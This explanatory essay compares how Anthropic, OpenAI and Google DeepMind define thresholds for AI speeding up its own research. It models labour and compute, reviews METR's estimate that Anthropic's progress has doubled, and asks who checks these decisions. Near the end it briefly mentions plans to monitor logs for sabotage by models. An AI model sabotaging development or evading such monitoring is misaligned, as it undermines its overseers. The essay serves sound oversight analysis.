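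OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) sets two levels for AI self-improvement. AI reaches "High" when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024. It reaches "Critical" when it is a superhuman research scientist, or when it has helped produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and kept up that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) also sets two levels. One requires AI that can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost. The other requires AI to have sped up progress "substantially" compared with the past.

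| Company | Replacing a described worker or team | Assisting every worker | Speeding up progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | All research scientists and engineers | None | 2 times |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | A superhuman research scientist | A mid-career assistant for each researcher | 5 times |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Any team that improves AI | None | "Substantially", with no number |

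The replacement thresholds are based on jobs, so AI that did 95 percent of the work of every researcher at Anthropic would not meet the company's replacement test. AI could reach OpenAI's assistant threshold by helping with tasks, without taking over any job. The speed thresholds measure the pace of progress, regardless of who does the work.

### Why the thresholds changed

Anthropic has changed its threshold several times, mostly because it was hard to apply. The first version of the policy, in 2023, had a threshold for AI that could copy itself and survive without help. In October 2024 Anthropic reduced that to a checkpoint for further testing and added a threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 it split this threshold in two, one for fully automating entry-level research work and one for dramatically accelerating progress.

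The entry-level threshold was whether a model could automate a single junior job. In February, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, it published a complete rewrite of the policy, in which the speed test was whether two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace were compressed into one.

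Readers pointed out that this threshold could mean doubling AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic chose progress, which is a much higher bar because researchers also need computing power. In July it decided that AI would not meet the threshold merely by offsetting a slowdown. For example, if good ideas were running out and the pace of progress would have halved without AI, AI could double the pace relative to that baseline just by keeping it steady. Anthropic excluded such cases because the threshold is meant to detect the start of a process that feeds on itself. It added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

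OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, treated research ability as part of a broader category called model autonomy. In the 2025 rewrite, OpenAI made self-improvement a separate category and moved self-copying to a list of risks for further study, because it kept binding levels only for risks it considered both severe and measurable. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, gave a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of significant acceleration. The 2025 version gives no such example, which leaves the company more room to decide what counts.

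### Replacing the staff or doing half the work

The AI Futures Project defines its milestones in terms of jobs. Its "automated coder" could replace the entire software engineering staff of a leading AI project, as Todd summarises it, and its "superhuman AI researcher" could automate all AI research. The test for the researcher, described earlier, is whether a company would rather lose all its human researchers or all its AI. The question is clear, but no company would run the experiment, so the answer has to come from people's opinions about what would happen.

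The two milestones also show that the date when a job counts as automated depends on how the occupation is defined. An AI that writes and fixes all the code has replaced the software engineers, but not researchers who write code for a third of the day and spend the rest choosing experiments and interpreting results. If a company employed the same people for both kinds of work, that AI would not have replaced any of them.

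Sarma and colleagues suggest a task-based trigger. If AI systems substantially automated more than 50 percent of AI research, they write, governments and companies should revise plans that assume AGI is a long way off. They do not specify whether to count tasks, hours or projects, or how much human involvement "substantially" allows. The trigger is not tied to any safety measure, so its vagueness matters less than it would in a company's policy. Another of their triggers is AI that can complete several-week software projects without help. Models can already finish tasks that take a person about a week, and at the reported doubling time of 3.6 months, they would be able to finish two-week tasks within four months.

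### How much research must AI do to double progress?

AI progress depends on computing power for training and on better software, such as more efficient training methods. Anthropic's policy gives the example of a year in which training computation triples and software becomes three times as efficient, for a ninefold improvement overall. Doubling the rate of progress would then mean an 81-fold improvement in a year (9 × 9). If computation still only tripled, software would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of software progress at the usual rate (3 × 3 × 3).

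Researchers' labour is only one input to better software, since they also need computers to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that labour and computing for experiments matter about equally, so that software progress rises with the square root of labour. Tripling software progress then takes nine times as much labour. If AI takes over a share h of research hours for free and the researchers use the time they save for more research, labour rises by a factor L:

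L = 1 / (1 − h)

overall speed = (1 + √L) / 2

The table applies these formulas to the thresholds.

| Share of research hours AI takes over | Labour | Software progress | Overall progress | Comparable threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times | None |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times | RAND's trigger, if counted in hours |
| 89% | 9 times | 3 times | 2 times | Anthropic's doubling |
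| 99% | 81 times | 9 times | 5 times | OpenAI's "Critical" |
| 100% | No limit | No limit | No limit | Replacement of all researchers |

On these assumptions, the RAND trigger comes long before Anthropic's, which comes before AI can replace the staff. If giving every researcher an assistant doubles the available labour, OpenAI's "High" level might belong in the second row, and its "Critical" level is forty times higher on the labour scale.

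The last row shows a weakness in the formula, because unlimited labour could not produce unlimited progress with a fixed number of computers for experiments. If computing limits progress more than Cotra assumes, as in the growth models where scarce tasks hold back output, then every speed-based threshold requires more automation, and some may be out of reach. The formulas also ignore the time people spend checking AI's work. Cotra adds that ideas get harder to find as progress speeds up, so the extra labour has to keep growing to sustain a faster pace. She estimates that Anthropic might now need about ten times its unaided labour to go twice as fast.

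### Google DeepMind and Anthropic in late 2026

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company attributed an unusually high score for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

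The formulas show that a high share of AI-written code can go with either no visible acceleration or a doubling of research progress, depending on how much of the other work AI does. Suppose writing code takes 30 percent of research hours and AI takes over all of it. Overall progress is then only about 10 percent faster. If AI also took over 84 percent of the other work, progress would double, but AI's share of the code would still be 100 percent.

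The 88 percent figure doesn't measure hours either, because a change counts as needing a person whether she typed one sentence of instructions or rewrote half the code. It does show that people remain involved in most of the work, as we would expect if they were a bottleneck.

A rise in the amount of code is just as hard to interpret. One argument in the discussion of a LessWrong post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, is that if other work is a strict bottleneck and used to take half the researchers' time, faster coding can at most double their useful output of code. A larger increase would mean that some of the code was of little use, or that researchers had found ways to replace other work with easily produced code, for instance by running many more experiments.

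METR reached a different result at Anthropic, where its staff spent eleven weeks from August to October interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing and staff numbers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

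The estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

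METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the present acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain it. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI alone is speeding up progress by about 1.7 times, a level reached five months earlier than in their *AI 2027* scenario. This would not meet a strict rule requiring AI alone to double the rate of progress, but Anthropic's rule requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

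Anthropic is much further from the threshold under the replacement test. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". AI may therefore have doubled the pace of research at Anthropic without fully doing any of the research jobs. The companies' statements may also differ less than they seem to. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a Google DeepMind executive, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International. His statement is hard to reconcile with the October report unless the situation changed within weeks.

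### The announcement of 10 November

In the documents for its planned share sale, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of the passage. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall pace and the models it expected to build rather than by the performance of its current models.

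The day before, Anthropic's technical description of Claude Mythos 5.2 had concluded that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's rate of progress. They show that a threshold for speed does not apply to an individual model the way a threshold for replacing a worker does.

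The question had been close since the summer. In its public August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private report's figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

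"Less than a factor of two" accurately describes 1.97, but it gave readers the impression of a comfortable margin. With estimates that range from 1.1 to 2.9, nobody can tell 1.97 from 2.03, so a policy that treats them differently will always leave the company some choice about when to say it has crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence, concluded from the published report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold on observed progress.

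### Is speed a better trigger than a share?

The argument for a trigger based on speed is that it measures the danger directly. If capabilities start to improve twice as fast, safety work has half the time, whatever share of the research AI does. A trigger based on replacing researchers would miss this. When Anthropic argued in February that the risk from automated research was low, METR (2026) objected that progress could accelerate substantially well before full automation. METR's November estimate suggests that such acceleration has since happened.

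A speed trigger also does not depend on a list of tasks. With a task-based trigger, a company could reach 50 percent automation sooner by splitting the easy research tasks more finely, or later by having a person approve each result. A rate of improvement is harder to change in these ways, although a company could still choose the benchmarks.

The speed of AI progress is a late sign that research has been automated. A model's benchmark scores reflect research that finished months before, and Anthropic's standard for past progress covers at least three generations of models. By the time the trend has visibly changed, the faster research is well under way. Benchmarks also cover mostly tasks with clear answers, and the newest models are close to the maximum score on many of them, which could hide further gains. Progress can also speed up for other reasons, such as a company buying twice as many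 computers or hiring a better team.

Anthropic's phrase "observe or expect" is a reasonable way to deal with the delay, and OpenAI's charter relies on a forecast for the same reason. But outsiders can check an observation more easily than an expectation. Zinner notes that Anthropic does not specify in its filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

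Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them are quicker to collect but unreliable. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. Repeating the trial has become difficult, partly because many developers no longer want to work without AI, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes its search for better methods. In a May survey, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. These results are a reason for caution about the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report, even though it is close to Cotra's calculated figure of ten.

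The speed of research progress is the better trigger for the strongest precautions, but the share of research hours automated would make a better early warning because it rises before progress visibly accelerates. In the table above, AI has taken over half the hours when progress is only 1.2 times as fast, a change that METR's methods could easily miss. A company could measure hours by sampling what its researchers do each week, as long as it counted the time they spend instructing and checking AI. The share of jobs replaced rises last and is the least useful of the three measures. Anthropic already acknowledges in its policy that thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure might be sensible, paired with milder precautions.

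### Who checks the decision?

All three companies decide for themselves whether they have reached their thresholds. METR had unusual access to Anthropic, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers, which may well be true, since details of how one company doubled its pace would be useful to its rivals. Because of the redactions, the public has to take METR's word for the main conclusion, which METR itself considers less than ideal. The redacted material includes the forecasts for future models on which Anthropic based its announcement.

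METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models. One member of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. The earlier review of the February report was also limited, because Anthropic's case relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that were not public, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

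Sarma and colleagues want AI companies to measure the automation of their research in a standard way, but expect each company to hesitate to go first because the figures could help competitors or attract regulators. Without a common method, Google DeepMind's steady index and Anthropic's doubled one are not really comparable, because the two companies use different benchmarks and may have different amounts of computing power per researcher.

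Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for signs of sabotage by people or models, pursue ambitious security research, and systematically test its models' alignment. The policy requires a delay mainly if Anthropic has a clear lead, with no competitor close to a similar model, or if there is strong evidence that every competitor that is close has good safety measures that Anthropic does not yet match. Neither condition seems likely to apply, because OpenAI and Google are close behind and nobody outside those companies can verify their safety measures.

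The threshold has one firm consequence. If a risk report covers a model that has crossed it and the public version leaves out important evidence, Anthropic must give an outside reviewer a nearly complete copy and let the reviewer publish a judgment. It is unclear whether this rule already applies, because Anthropic has declared that its rate of progress meets the threshold but has not said that any model does. Its next risk report is due by about February 2027.
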